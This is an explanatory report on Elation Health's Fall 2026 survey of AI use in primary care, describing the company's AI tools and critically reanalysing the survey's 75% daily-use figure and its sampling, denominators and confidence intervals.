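# Elation Health's Fall 2026 survey of AI use in primary care

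## What is AI used for in primary care, and who is Elation Health?

Primary care is the general medical care a person seeks first for a new complaint, from clinicians who also keep track of that person's health for years. In the United States, primary care clinicians are mostly family physicians, general internists, pediatricians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. In one morning, a clinician might adjust a blood pressure drug, look into a cough, vaccinate a child, refer someone to a cardiologist and review a diabetic patient's lab results. They work with medical assistants, front desk staff and usually someone who handles billing. Hospitals, insurers and investors own many of these practices. An independent practice is one owned by its clinicians.

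Nearly all of this work passes through the electronic health record, or EHR, the software in which a practice keeps its patients' charts, orders and notes. Each visit needs a note, which the next clinician to see the patient will rely on. Under fee-for-service payment, where an insurer pays for each visit or procedure, the note is also the evidence for the bill. Lab results, refill requests, messages from patients and forms from insurers arrive between visits. Clinicians do the charting and messages that don't fit into the clinic day in the evening, and they often call this after-hours work "pajama time."

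In Heidi's *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis* (2026), a survey of 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries, 88% named documentation as their most time-consuming task. Heidi sells AI to clinicians, its respondents were not all in primary care or in the United States, and the figure doesn't show how many hours documentation takes. People still cite a 2016 study for that, including Doximity, an online network for US medical professionals, in its own report on AI. The study found that for every hour with patients, physicians spent nearly two more on the EHR and desk work, and then another one to two hours on clerical work each night. It timed physicians in four specialties before any of the tools below existed, so it is better evidence of why clinicians wanted help than of how much they work now.

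Clinicians who say they use AI at work may be using any of several tools, which differ considerably in how they work and what can go wrong. Doximity surveyed 3,151 US physicians in two rounds. In the second, which ended in January 2026, the most common use was searching the medical literature (35%, up from 22% the previous spring), followed by using software that writes visit notes from the conversation (29%). Physicians also used AI to draft letters, write educational material for patients, correspond with insurers and summarize long records. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) describes a newer survey in which many physicians used AI to review literature and make clinical decisions.

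### The ambient scribe

An ambient scribe is AI that listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. Without one, the clinician either types notes while talking with the patient or writes them from memory afterward. Elation Health, whose survey this report covers, sells an ambient scribe called Note Assist.

The process starts with the patient's consent. Laws on recording conversations vary by location, and Elation Health's *Note Assist Guide* makes clinicians responsible for knowing the local laws and getting the patient's agreement, ideally before or during the visit. The company supplies a script in which the clinician explains that the software will turn the conversation into a summary, which the clinician will then review, and asks for consent for today's visit and future visits together. Anyone may ask to pause or stop the recording during the visit,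 according to Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation FAQs*, written for patients of that Philadelphia health system.

The clinician then opens the patient's chart in a web browser, on a computer, tablet or phone, and starts recording. The device's microphone has to pick up both voices, so in a video visit the clinician uses speakers instead of headphones. Recordings have no time limit. Recording pauses if the internet connection drops or if the clinician opens another patient's chart.

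While the two people talk, speech-recognition software turns the audio into text almost immediately. Some medical words sound nearly alike, so the software uses context to tell them apart. If the conversation has been about high blood pressure readings, "hypertension" is a better guess than "hypotension." Elation erases the audio once the transcript exists.

At the end of the session, a large language model writes the note. This kind of program is trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next, and it can turn a rambling conversation into a fluent clinical note. It summarizes what was said and sorts it into the note's fixed sections. Blood pressure read aloud goes into the vital signs, symptoms into the history, examination findings into the physical exam, diagnoses into the assessment, and patient instructions into the care plan. The model omits small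 talk, such as a conversation about parking, but may keep details about how the patient lives if they seem relevant. Clinicians get better results if they say aloud what they would once have typed, such as which part of the body they are examining. Note Assist leaves the review of systems, a standard symptom checklist, empty. If the draft already contains text, new material that conflicts with it may replace it.

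In the last step, the clinician edits and signs the draft. The clinician can change or delete anything in it, or request a new draft, which permanently replaces the earlier one. Signing makes the text part of the medical record. Elation Health's *Decision Support Interventions Regulatory Documentation* states that whoever signs the note is responsible for its content, and warns that AI output may be factually incorrect. The design therefore depends on the clinician reading the draft carefully before signing it.

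Elation keeps the transcript in an archive for 14 days after the note is signed, or up to 60 days if the practice has asked the support team for an extension, and then erases it. Since the audio is already gone, nobody can check the note against the conversation after that unless the clinician has kept a copy of the transcript. Elation made it easier to keep one in 2026 by adding a button to copy or download the transcript, according to Elation Health's *Product Updates June 2026* (2026). The consent script correctly tells patients that the audio will not be saved, but it does not mention that a written transcript is kept after the visit.

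Elation also sells the scribe with a companion feature called Actions. If a clinician tells a patient that she will order a blood test and send a prescription to the pharmacy, Actions drafts the lab order and the prescription and adds them to a list of follow-up tasks. Elation Health's *A better AI-powered scribe* gives referrals and patient messages as other examples. It also lists support for 14 languages.

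An Elation subscription includes ten AI-written notes a month, and heavier use costs extra. Elation advertises time savings of 12 minutes a visit, or about two hours a day, which implies roughly ten visits in a typical day. At that rate, the included notes would last one clinician about a day. A draft counts toward the ten even if the clinician deletes it.

### Reading the chart and the literature

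A clinician has to know what is already in a patient's chart before adding to it. In primary care, the chart can hold decades of notes, lab results and letters from specialists, with a lot of repetition and some contradictions. Kyna Fong, Elation's co-founder and chief executive, described clinicians as "data rich and insights poor" in an interview for Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*.

Elation addresses this with a feature called Clinical Insights. The clinician types a question into the search box at the top of the chart or presses a preset button, such as one for a summary of the last three visits. A language model receives a defined portion of the chart and writes a short answer with numbered citations. Clicking a number opens the source of the statement, such as a note or lab report, and the clinician can type follow-up questions in a box underneath, as Elation Health's *Using the search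 tool in your patient chart* explains.

Citations let a clinician check what a summary contains but are not much help in finding what it leaves out. According to Elation Health's *Elation AI FAQ*, the model works from the last ten structured lab reports, summaries of up to 20 recent signed visit notes and up to 20 phone, email and similar notes, along with lists of the patient's problems, drugs, allergies, vital signs and vaccinations. It does not receive unsigned drafts, confidential notes, images or records from outside the Elation chart. A note from ten years ago can easily fall outside these limits, and Elation warns that an answer may be incomplete without any sign that something is missing. In June 2026 the company added more information about time windows and data limits to the answers, which should help somewhat.

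Elation launched Clinical Insights in September 2025 on another company's model and finished moving it to Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, that November. Anthropic's customer story *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude* identifies the version as Claude Haiku 4.5. Before the switch, the median wait for first results was 26 seconds, which is long when the patient is already in the room. The wait fell by 61% after the switch. If both figures refer to the same measurement, the new wait was about 10 seconds. That is the time until text begins to appear, since the answer now streams onto the screen as the model generates it. Both companies published the 61% figure in promotional material without explaining how it was measured.

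The usage figures are less reliable. Elation Health announced in January 2026 that use of Clinical Insights had doubled since the switch, but Fierce Healthcare, covering the same announcement, reported a threefold rise. The most likely explanation seems to be a mix-up, because Anthropic reports that use of Clinical Insights doubled, while adoption of all Elation's AI tools has more than tripled since August 2025.

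Some of this has changed during 2026. Since March, Elation has stored the results of its AI analysis of a patient's medications for 24 hours, so they load immediately when someone opens them again the same day, according to Elation Health's *Product Updates March 2026* (2026). In April the company added a heart disease risk calculator to Clinical Insights. Elation's undated help pages now describe a tool called "Elation AI," which sits in the same place in the chart and does the same job. It is probably Clinical Insights under a new name, although Elation does not say so there. The company also says it uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, without specifying which features use which models, so Haiku 4.5 may no longer be the only model behind the tool in December 2026. Elation's product updates for April, June and July contain no new speed figure, and the 61% is best read as the effect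 of one switch in late 2025.

Medication reconciliation is a narrower kind of chart review. SUNY Downstate's *Medication Reconciliation Essentials* (2025) defines it as comparing the drugs a patient is taking with those newly ordered or planned, and resolving discrepancies: a drug missing from the list, the same drug listed twice, or two drugs that interact badly. Medication lists quickly become outdated because patients see several doctors and stop taking drugs without telling anyone. In Elation, a practice can first download a record of what pharmacies have dispensed, including drugs that other physicians prescribed. The record comes through Surescripts, a network that carries prescription data, and a summary of the downloaded fills appears at the top of the chart, as Elation Health's *Merging/reconciling downloaded meds with existing meds* describes.

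The Medication Reconciliation feature then shows the active drugs and flags any that look outdated. The user discontinues those that no longer apply, one at a time or in bulk, and can comment on whether the patient actually takes the listed drugs. AI seems to be used mainly for the flagging, which Fierce Healthcare's *Primary care doctors say AI saves time* mentions among the features Elation's users find most useful. According to Elation Health's *Reconciling active medications*, clicking to complete the task immediately updates the permanent medication list, and any user in the practice can do this, including a medical assistant.

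In a literature search, a clinician asks about medicine in general rather than about one patient. The question might be which drug to add when the first one has not lowered a patient's blood sugar enough. The tool writes an answer and links it to sources. Wolters Kluwer (2026), the publisher of UpToDate, a reference work many clinicians already consult, describes a version called UpToDate Expert AI whose answers link directly to the articles its editors maintain. A general chatbot may answer the same question from its training alone, in which case it will miss any guideline revised or drug recalled since then. In practice, questions about a patient and questions about medicine overlap. Elation encourages clinicians to put medical questions to its chart tool as well, from quick checks for drug interactions to help in thinking through a diagnosis.

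### Letters, codes and claims

Primary care practices write many letters, including referrals to specialists and letters that employers, schools or insurers may need. Many insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve certain drugs or tests before they will pay for them, and the practice has to make the case in writing. Elation's tool for this work, Wordsmith, uses details from the chart to draft referral letters, care coordination notes and messages to patients in a tone and format the clinician chooses, and the company gave it fuller access to the chart in July 2026, according to Elation Health's *Product Updates July 2026* (2026). It works like the scribe, except that the model starts from the record instead of a conversation, and a person reads the draft before it goes out.

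US insurers expect bills to list diagnoses in one coding system, ICD-10, and services mostly in another, CPT. Under fee-for-service, these codes largely determine what the practice earns. Note Assist writes the name of the diagnosis but not the code, which the clinician searches for by clicking on the name. A separate product, AI Billing, handles billing once the note is signed.

*Elation Health Launches Automated Payment Posting* (Jasmine Pennic, 2026) describes how the company's software handles billing. When the clinician signs a note, AI models read it and draft diagnosis and procedure codes that fit the practice's past billing. Other software looks for services that practices often forget to bill, such as Medicare's Annual Wellness Visit. The system checks the claim against the patient's insurance eligibility, the fee schedule and the insurer's policies before it leaves the practice.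 Since October 2026, the software has also matched the insurer's payment to the patient's account. A straightforward claim can go from signed note to recorded payment without anyone in the billing office handling it. By Elation's own figures, manual work per claim has fallen by more than 70% since March 2026.

The suggested codes draw on the practice's own claims history but not on other practices' data, according to Elation Health's *AI Billing Introduction*. An administrator can turn the feature off. Since June 2026, each suggested code has come with a short reason and the passage of the note that supports it. This matters more when one tool's output feeds the next, because a mistake in the scribe's draft that the clinician misses can end up in the codes and the claim.

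"Using AI" is also a loose phrase in billing. In a practice with AI Billing, AI may work on most of a physician's claims without her ever opening an AI tool. The biller who spends the day reviewing its suggestions uses AI far more than she does.

### The company

Elation Health is a San Francisco company that has been in business since 2010. Its main products are an EHR and a billing system for primary care, and it has been adding AI features to them quickly since August 2025. Besides the tools above, these include Smart Intake, which converts paper forms into digital ones, and Elation Analyst, which lets a practice ask questions about its own data in plain English. The company's *Elation's AI-powered EHR is now powered by Claude* presents them all as one "AI-native" platform.

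Elation's customers tend to be small, independent practices. Anthropic's description lists independent practices, larger groups led by primary care, direct primary care practices, and concierge clinics. In direct primary care, patients pay the practice a regular fee, usually in place of insurance billing. In concierge clinics, they pay a fee for easier access to the doctor, often on top of insurance. KLAS, a firm that rates health software, ranked Elation first in its category for independent practices of one to ten physicians in both 2025 and 2026. Elation Health (2025) also announced a collaboration with a larger partner, Seoul Medical Group, which is a network of independent physicians that serves mainly Korean American patients in seven US markets.

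In its April statement, *Elation Survey Reveals 8 out of 10 Primary Care Physicians Are Concerned* (2026), Elation Health claimed more than 50,000 clinical users and 24 million patients, up from 46,000 users four months earlier. The statement doesn't define "clinical users," which is the company's own term. Trade reporters have changed it to "clinicians," but it may well include nurses and medical assistants. The statement also covers a survey of 280 clinicians on the platform, 52% of whom had no affiliation with any health system or with the usual kinds of physician network. Unaffiliated practices are only one part of American primary care, and people who work in them choose their own software more often than hospital employees do.

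Elation sells the kind of tool its survey asks about. It earns money when practices move from ten free notes a month to a paid plan, and its AI features are a large part of its pitch to new customers. It also uses survey answers in its marketing. The time-savings calculator on its product page is based on a 2024 survey in which users reported saving 13 minutes a visit. The answers could still be honest, but Elation wrote the questions, chose whom to ask and published the results, and it stands to gain if practices come to see AI as essential.

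For its Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey, Elation asked its own users in late September and early October 2026 how they use AI, what they want from it and whether primary care practices will come to need it. Fred Pennic (2026), in *Elation Health Fall 2026 Primary Care AI Survey*, reported the survey's release on December 1, 2026.

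## What did the survey find?

Elation surveyed 142 people who already use AI: 120 clinicians, 18 administrators and 4 billers. Of the clinicians, 75% use AI every day, and 75% expect it to become necessary for primary care practices to sustain themselves. These two results made the headlines. Elation also asked what AI had done for its users so far, how they would like to use the time it saves, what makes them trust an AI tool, what worries them about it, and what they want from federal regulators. Fred Pennic gave the fullest press account of the answers in HIT Consultant, a health technology news site.

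Pennic paraphrases the questions and rarely gives the answer options, so it is unclear how Elation defined AI, what it counted as daily use, and which other answers people could have chosen. The table shows the results that let readers compare clinicians with everyone else.

| Result | Clinicians (120) | Administrators and billers (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI every day | 75% | 64% |
| Use AI at least weekly | 92% | 82% |
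| Expect AI to become necessary for practices | 75% | 73% or 77%* |
| Say AI saves them time | 64% | 68% |
| Report less stress or burnout | 48% | 32% |
| Top wish for saved time: less after-hours work | 32% | 41% |
| Top wish for saved time: seeing more patients | 1% | 9%* |
| Want AI to assist and clinicians to stay in charge | 91% | 77% or 82%* |
| Name cost as a barrier | 20% | 23% |
| Highly concerned about accuracy and liability | 67% | 73% |
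| Highly concerned about privacy, security and compliance | 56% | 77% |

The starred figures are calculated by subtraction, because Pennic gives only the results for clinicians and for all 142 respondents. For example, 1% of the clinicians is one person and 2% of all respondents is three people, so two of the 22 administrators and billers must have put seeing more patients first. The calculation assumes that everyone answered the question. Where rounding leaves two possible values, the table shows both. Pennic attributes the last two figures in the right-hand column, 73% and 77%, to administrators alone, but no whole number of the 18 administrators gives either percentage, whereas 16 and 17 of the 22 administrators and billers do.

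Each of the 22 administrators and billers counts for about 4.5 percentage points. If three more of them had reported daily use, their figure would have been higher than the clinicians'. Even the widest gap in the table, on privacy, equals only about five people. That gap may still be real, since in a small practice it is often the administrator who has to deal with a data breach.

### Daily use

Of the 120 clinicians, about 90 use AI every day, another 20 use it at least once a week, and 10 use it less often. Elation's figure for daily use in May 2025 was 45%, but that survey covered fewer kinds of AI.

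These answers are self-reported and don't show how much each respondent uses AI. A physician who records every visit with an ambient scribe and one who looks up a single drug dose each morning could both truthfully answer "daily." Administrators and billers probably had different tools in mind, such as the AI billing features that Elation Health (2026) promoted to family physicians in August, a few weeks before the survey began.

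### Two results in one headline

Pennic's article reports separately that 75% of clinicians use AI daily and that 75% see it as necessary for practice sustainability. It doesn't give the number of clinicians who fall into both groups. Most readers would take its headline, "75% Use AI Daily and See It as Necessary for Practice Sustainability," to mean that the same clinicians do both.

Based on the two percentages, between 50% and 75% of the 120 clinicians both use AI daily and expect it to become necessary. Thirty don't use AI daily, and 30 don't expect it to become necessary. If these are the same 30 people, the other 90 do both, and the headline is correct. If they are 60 different people, only the other 60 do both.

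If the two answers were unrelated, about 56% of the clinicians (three quarters of three quarters) would have given both. The true share is probably higher, because people who use a tool every day tend to think it matters. A share as low as 50% is consistent with the published figures, but it would be strange. All 30 of the less frequent users would have to expect AI to become necessary, while a third of the daily users did not. Elation could find the exact share by counting the clinicians who gave both answers.

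The headline also states a forecast in the present tense. According to Pennic's text, clinicians said that AI "will probably or definitely become necessary" for the financial and operational sustainability of primary care practices. Someone can believe that and still think practices manage well without AI today. Yesil (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors Daily AI Usage Hits 75 Percent*, went further and concluded that automation in the EHR "is now essential for practice sustainability." Yesil, a physician who runs a website on health AI, does warn that the data are self-reported. But no result in the survey shows that practices need AI now, and a survey of opinions could hardly show it.

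Even as a forecast, the result is vague. Pennic doesn't separate "probably" from "definitely," so most of the 90 clinicians may have chosen the weaker answer. Pennic also mentions no time frame, so a clinician who expects AI to be unavoidable by next year counts the same as one thinking of 2040. The question combines financial and operational sustainability, although a practice could come to depend on AI for its paperwork without earning any more from it. And it isn't clear whether respondents meant their own practices or primary care as a whole.

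### What AI has done for its users

The most common benefit was saving time, reported by 64% of clinicians. Other reported benefits were less stress or burnout (48%), feeling more engaged with patients during visits (46%), less cognitive burden (42%) and greater joy in their work (29%). Cognitive burden is the mental effort of keeping track of several things at once, such as listening to a patient while remembering what to put in the note.

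Pennic's account does not give the amount of time saved, so the 64% may include people who save two hours a day and people who save five minutes. It also attributes these benefits to "Elation's AI-powered platform." If Elation asked only about its own tools, a clinician who relies on another company's chatbot might use AI every day and still have no benefit to report. If the question covered all AI, at least 13 clinicians use it every day without reporting that it saves them time, since about 43 did not report saving time and only 30 use AI less than daily. They may value it for something else, such as a better note or a quick second opinion.

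By the same arithmetic, at least 13 clinicians expect AI to become necessary for practices but don't report that it saves them time. They may have been thinking of billing, or assuming that AI will improve.

In an earlier Elation Health survey, 67% of clinicians believed AI could decrease stress and burnout, 65% that it could give them more time and focus for patients, 60% that it could reduce cognitive burden, and 59% that it could increase their joy in medicine. The shares who reported these benefits in 2026 were 18 or 19 percentage points lower for the first three and 30 points lower for joy, but the ranking was the same. The comparison is rough because the respondents and questions were different, and it is easier to believe AI could help than to report that it has.

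### What they want to do with the time

Elation asked respondents for the most important way they would like AI to give them time back. Among clinicians, 37% chose more time with patients and 32% chose less after-hours work. Another 12% wanted to focus on patients with more complex needs, and 12% on preventive care. Only one of the 120 clinicians (1%) chose seeing more patients.

Pennic adds the two most popular answers together and reports that 69% want time back for the way they already practice. The sum is correct, but it combines two different wishes, more time with patients and less after-hours work. A physician who spends five more minutes with each patient may not get home any earlier. Administrators and billers leaned more toward less after-hours work, with 41% putting it first.

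The 1% figure may understate interest in seeing more patients, because each person could choose only one answer and this could have been nearly everyone's second choice. If Elation's question was close to Pennic's paraphrase, it also steered people away from that answer, because filling the saved time with more visits is an odd way to get time back. The result shows what clinicians would like most, not what they do with the time or what the practice's owner will ask of them. Yesil also blurs this distinction, writing that clinicians "are using it as a buffer against clinical exhaustion," when the question was about what they wanted.

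This answer is in some tension with the forecast about sustainability. Under fee-for-service, AI can raise a practice's income most directly by letting clinicians fit in more visits, but almost none of them put that first. Those who expect AI to become financially necessary may be counting on lower costs or better billing instead.

### Control and accuracy

The survey's most lopsided result was that 91% of clinicians, and 89% of all respondents, want AI to assist while clinicians stay in charge of decisions. This is hard to interpret without knowing the other answer choices. If the other choices were to let AI make decisions or to avoid AI altogether, the 91% chose the only moderate option. The statement also sounds much like marketing from Elation Health, which describes its chart tool as designed "to keep physicians firmly in control of clinical decisions."

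Elation also asked two questions that had respondents weigh control against other factors. Asked what gives them the most confidence in an AI tool, 53% of clinicians named keeping the final decision, 43% named clinical development and validation, and 36% named integration with the EHR. They could evidently pick more than one answer, since the figures total more than 100%. Asked for the single factor that would decide whether they adopt a tool, 45% chose accuracy and reliability, 18% chose control over the AI's decisions, and 15% chose speed and efficiency.

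Control therefore comes first when clinicians can name several things and a distant second when they have to choose one. Pennic calls it the "non-negotiable foundation of trust," which fits the first question better than the second. The two answers are compatible, though. A clinician who has the final say over an unreliable tool has to check everything it produces and may save no time, so it makes sense to want accuracy first and to keep the final decision for cases where the tool is wrong.

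### Barriers and worries

Clinicians named cost most often as a barrier (20%), followed by doubts about trust or accuracy (19%) and the time it takes to learn a tool or adjust the practice's workflow (12%). Only one more clinician named cost than trust or accuracy, so the two are effectively tied. All of these clinicians already use AI, so the figures leave out those who find it too expensive or too unreliable to use at all.

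Many more clinicians worry about accuracy than call it a barrier, since they can worry about a tool's mistakes and still use it. On a scale from 1 to 5, 67% rated their concern about accuracy and liability at 4 or 5. About 90 of the 120 clinicians use AI daily and about 80 are highly concerned, so at least 50, or 42% of all respondents, must be daily users who are highly concerned.

The item also combines two worries that call for different remedies, and Pennic reports one figure for both. A clinician may fear that a wrong dose in a draft will harm a patient, or that she will be sued for an error she signed off on. A more accurate model would help with both worries, but a law that shifted some liability to the software company would help only with the second.

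Privacy, security and compliance worried fewer clinicians (56%), although for administrators and billers it was slightly ahead of accuracy and liability.

### Federal rules

On federal oversight, 38% favored clear guardrails that still leave room for innovation, and 20% supported comprehensive standards. If respondents could choose only one position, the other 42% wanted something else or had no opinion. Pennic doesn't specify whether these percentages describe clinicians or all respondents. Few people would object to the most popular option as worded, since it offers both safety and progress. A clinician who chose it might still oppose any particular rule.

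In the same set of questions, 63% said federal AI policy had made no difference so far. Two weeks before the survey opened, *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions* (Landi, 2026) reported that clinical AI had become a top strategic priority for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare. But an agency's priorities can take a long time to reach a small practice, and much of the rule-making is happening in the states. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) described in December the states' often differing rules on ambient scribes, chatbot disclosures and AI in mental health care. A clinician could therefore see no effect from federal policy and still have to change how she records a visit because of a state law.

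## Whom does the 75% describe?

The 75% describes 120 clinicians who work in Elation's software, already use AI, and chose to answer a survey about it. Elation opened the survey on September 23, 2026 to its "live" users, presumably people whose practices have finished moving onto the software. Pennic gives October 2 as the closing date but notes that the charts in Elation's report show October 6. The difference would matter only if the text and the charts were based on different sets of answers.

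In that time 218 people responded: 163 clinicians, 43 administrators and operations staff, and 12 billers. Of these, 179 (82%) finished the questionnaire. Elation based its main results on only the 142 respondents who use AI, leaving out 76 people, about a third of the total.

Pennic doesn't say how many of the 76 don't use AI and how many stopped partway through the survey. But only 39 people failed to finish, so at least 37 of the 76 finished and were still left out of the base, presumably because they told Elation that they don't use AI.

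Elation kept 74% of the clinicians who responded but only 40% of the administrators and billers (22 of 55). Daily use looks fairly similar among the AI users it kept, at 75% of clinicians and 64% of administrators and billers. Those daily users make up 55% of all the clinicians who responded but only 25% of all the administrators and billers.

### Putting the non-users back

Leaving out people who never use AI raises the percentage who use it daily, because it shrinks the group without removing any daily users. The size of the increase here depends on the 43 clinicians who responded but aren't in the base.

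The base contains about 90 clinicians who use AI every day. If none of the other 43 does, the share among all 163 is 55%. The highest possible share is 79%, because a clinician who finished the survey and uses AI should already be in the base, and only 39 people didn't finish. Reaching 79% would require every person who quit to be a clinician who uses AI daily. That is implausible, because people with no AI use to report seem more likely to abandon a survey about AI than people who use it every day.

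If Elation instead counted only people who finished the questionnaire, 142 of 179 used AI, or 79%, and three quarters of 79% is about 60%. But this assumes that, among people who finished, clinicians were no more likely than office staff to use AI, and they were probably more likely. If clinicians finished at the same 82% rate as everyone else, about 134 of them finished, and the 90 daily users are 67% of that group.

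Pennic doesn't report completions by role, so 67% is an estimate, but the published totals limit the possible range. At least 124 clinicians finished the survey, because only 39 people across all roles quit. At most 157 clinicians finished, because at least 22 of the 179 finishers were administrators or billers. Daily use among clinicians who finished was therefore between 57% and 73%, again assuming the base contains only finished questionnaires.

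| Clinicians counted | Daily users | Share | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 in Elation's base | 90 | 75% | Nothing more; this is the published figure |
| All 163 who responded | 90 | 55% | None of the other 43 uses AI daily |
| All 163 who responded | 129 | 79% | All 39 people who quit were clinicians who use AI daily |
| About 134 who finished | 90 | 67% | Clinicians finished at the overall rate, and the base has only finished questionnaires |

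The figure for the clinicians who responded most likely seems to be between 55% and 67%. That is still a majority, and a large one for technology this new, but it is well below 75%.

The forecast that practices will need AI comes from the same 120 people, and leaving out non-users may matter even more here. Clinicians who have decided against using AI seem likely to think that practices can do without it. In Elation Health's survey of 280 clinicians last winter, which included non-users, 58% saw AI as essential to the future of primary care. The question was different, so the gap between 58% and 75% proves little, but it is about the size one would expect from leaving out non-users.

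The winter survey also includes a percentage that covers only AI users. Elation announced that 98% of those who use AI tools reported positive effects. Since a little over 65% of respondents used AI, that is about 64% of everyone surveyed. In that case Elation named the smaller group in the same sentence, so a careful reader could calculate the share of all respondents.

Early coverage misstated whom the fall figure describes. Pennic gives the correct base in the opening summary but then writes that 75% of "surveyed" clinicians use AI daily, although the percentage covers only 120 of the 163 clinicians Elation surveyed. Yesil never mentions that the figure leaves out non-users, and describes a surge in adoption "among primary care clinicians." Yesil's headline also calls the clinicians doctors, although Pennic doesn't break the 120 down by profession.

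### How far chance could move the figures

If the 120 clinicians were a random draw from all the AI-using clinicians on Elation's platform, a second draw would pick different people and give a slightly different percentage. A 95% confidence interval is a range showing how much a result could vary because of this kind of chance.

The standard error of the 75% is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 / 120, or about 4 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 83%. The Wilson method, which works better in small samples, gives 67% to 82%.

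Elation has more than 50,000 clinical users. The chance error in a survey of 120 people depends far more on the size of the sample than on the size of the population. A random sample of 120 would give nearly the same confidence interval for 50,000 users as for 5,000.

The 22 administrators and billers are a bigger problem, since their 64% could be off by about 20 points either way.

The smallest result is that only one clinician put seeing more patients first. The usual formula doesn't work here because it gives a range that starts below zero, but the Wilson method gives about 0.1% to just under 5%. The result holds up because even at the top of that range, hardly any clinicians would put seeing more patients first.

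The 75% depends more on which clinicians are in the denominator than on chance. If only 90 of the 163 clinicians who responded use AI daily, the share is 55%, with an interval of about 48% to 63%. That doesn't overlap with the interval around the 75%, which runs from 67% to 82%.

These intervals may also be too narrow, because they are calculated as if each clinician answered independently. Colleagues in one practice tend to share software, subscriptions and habits. As an extreme example, if the 120 clinicians came in pairs from 60 practices and each pair always gave matching answers, the survey would have only 60 independent answers, and the range would widen to about 11 points either way. Pennic doesn't say how many practices took part.

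Whether to calculate an interval for a survey like this is open to debate. In a probability sample, researchers pick people at random from a list of nearly everyone in the population (American Association for Public Opinion Research [AAPOR], 2022). In an opt-in sample, people volunteer. According to AAPOR's *TI Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), researchers with an opt-in sample should give a measure of precision only if they also describe the model behind it in detail. Otherwise they should state that they didn't select the sample at random. Earlier AAPOR guidance (2016) lists the simple random-sample formula, used above, as one of four common approaches for such surveys.

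Pennic's article gives no margin of error, which is defensible. The intervals here are calculated as if the 120 clinicians were a random sample, which they almost certainly weren't, so the ranges are best read as the minimum uncertainty in the figures.

### Who answered and who didn't

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Pennic doesn't say whether Elation emailed every user, picked some at random or posted a link inside the software, and gives no response rate. The 218 responses would be a 22% response rate if Elation invited 1,000 people, but only about 0.4% if it invited all of its 50,000 clinical users.

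In a hypothetical survey, Elation invites 2,000 clinicians, half of whom use AI daily. Daily users are more interested in a survey about AI, so 12% of them answer, compared with 4% of the others. That gives 120 daily users and 40 others, so 75% of respondents use AI daily, although only 50% of the invited clinicians do. Inviting ten times as many people would produce the same 75% with a much narrower confidence interval, making the wrong answer look more certain.

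Elation's own data contain a hint of this. Last winter's survey was mainly about finances and working life, and a little over 65% of the clinicians who took it used AI. In the fall survey, which was about AI, at least 74% did. Eight months of growth or the change in subject could explain the difference, and the two samples aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

A low response rate wouldn't be unusual, and wouldn't by itself make the survey unreliable. For *The impact of survey mode on the response rate in a survey*, Weaver, Beebe and Rockwood (2019) surveyed a random sample of licensed Minnesota physicians, and 18.6% responded. *Getting physicians to open the survey* (2012), which tested whether a teaser on the envelope gets more doctors to reply, notes growing evidence that nonresponse bias doesn't rise and fall with the response rate. A survey with few replies can be accurate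 if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

Some studies have compared physicians who answer surveys with those who don't. *A method for achieving high response rates in national surveys of U.S. primary care physicians* (2018) covers 3,851 physicians who received a series of surveys. Men made up 60% of those who never answered and 51% of those who answered at least once, while the mix of specialties was about the same. Differences of that size would have a limited effect on most results. But sex and specialty are a poor guide to a physician's opinion of AI, and that opinion could have determined who opened Elation's survey.

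Ten days to two weeks is also a short time for busy people to respond. *Improving care for veterans' environmental exposure concerns* (2024) describes a survey in which 1,094 of 3,732 participants answered three weeks or more after the first invitation. Primary care physicians were 14% of these late responders and 8% of everyone else. The researchers used the late group as a stand-in for people who never answer, and concluded that the survey probably had too few primary care physicians. Elation's survey closed before its third week, so if its users behave similarly, it may have missed many of the most overloaded ones. Those clinicians might use AI more than others because they need it, or less because they lack time to learn it. In the veterans' survey, the late responders were no more motivated or knowledgeable about its subject than the rest.

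*The Accuracy of Measurements with Probability and Nonprobability Survey Samples* gives another reason for caution. It tested several kinds of US general-public surveys against 40 benchmarks. Random samples, whether by telephone or online, were the most accurate, even though their response rates had dropped substantially since an earlier comparison. Online panels that people join by choice were the least accurate. Elation's sample has the same weakness if the company took answers from whoever volunteered them, although its users signed up for medical records software rather than to take surveys.

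Researchers sometimes try to correct such samples by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. These methods require estimating each person's chance of taking part, which OPRE (2024), a research office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, calls unknown and unknowable. Pennic mentions no weighting in Elation's survey, and the published percentages match the unweighted counts.

Elation can learn more about its nonresponders than most survey researchers can, because they use its software every day. *Differences between doctors of medicine and dental medicine* (2022), which recruited participants through professional newsletters, notes that researchers often can't gauge the bias in an opt-in survey because they know nothing about the people who declined. In *Electronic Health Record Use Patterns Among Well-Being Survey Responders and Nonresponders*, Tawfik, Shanafelt and colleagues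 (2025) used EHR activity to study physicians who hadn't answered a survey. Elation could likewise check whether the clinicians who ignored its invitation open its AI tools less often than those who answered. Its logs wouldn't include chatbot use on a clinician's phone, but they would show a large difference in the use of Note Assist.

Such logs would also help with errors in self-reporting, which would remain even if every user had answered. A clinician who uses an ambient scribe four days out of five may well answer "daily," and someone who has just started using one may describe last week's use as a habit.

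### One company's customers

Elation surveyed only its own users, so the results would describe only them even if everyone invited had responded. Most primary care clinicians in the country could not have taken part, including any family physician employed by a hospital that uses another company's EHR. Survey researchers call this coverage error, which occurs when part of the population has no chance of being chosen.

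This could push the result in either direction. A small practice can buy a new tool without waiting for a hospital committee, and Elation puts its AI features directly in the chart, so its users may have taken up AI unusually early. But a large health system can pay for an AI scribe for all its doctors and train them to use it, while a solo physician has to find the money and the time.

Pennic gives no ages, specialties or practice sizes for the fall respondents. In the winter survey, 70% of respondents had practiced for 11 years or more. If the fall group was similar, its results mostly reflect the habits of established clinicians. The winter survey went to clinicians "actively using" the platform, so neither survey would have reached practices that had tried Elation and left.

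### The sponsor's interest

Elation sells AI tools, so it has an interest in favorable results. Elation Health's *Elation Survey* (2025), a press release from last November, said AI was helping clinicians deliver better care while saving time. The statement about the winter survey ends with an invitation to request a demonstration of the product.

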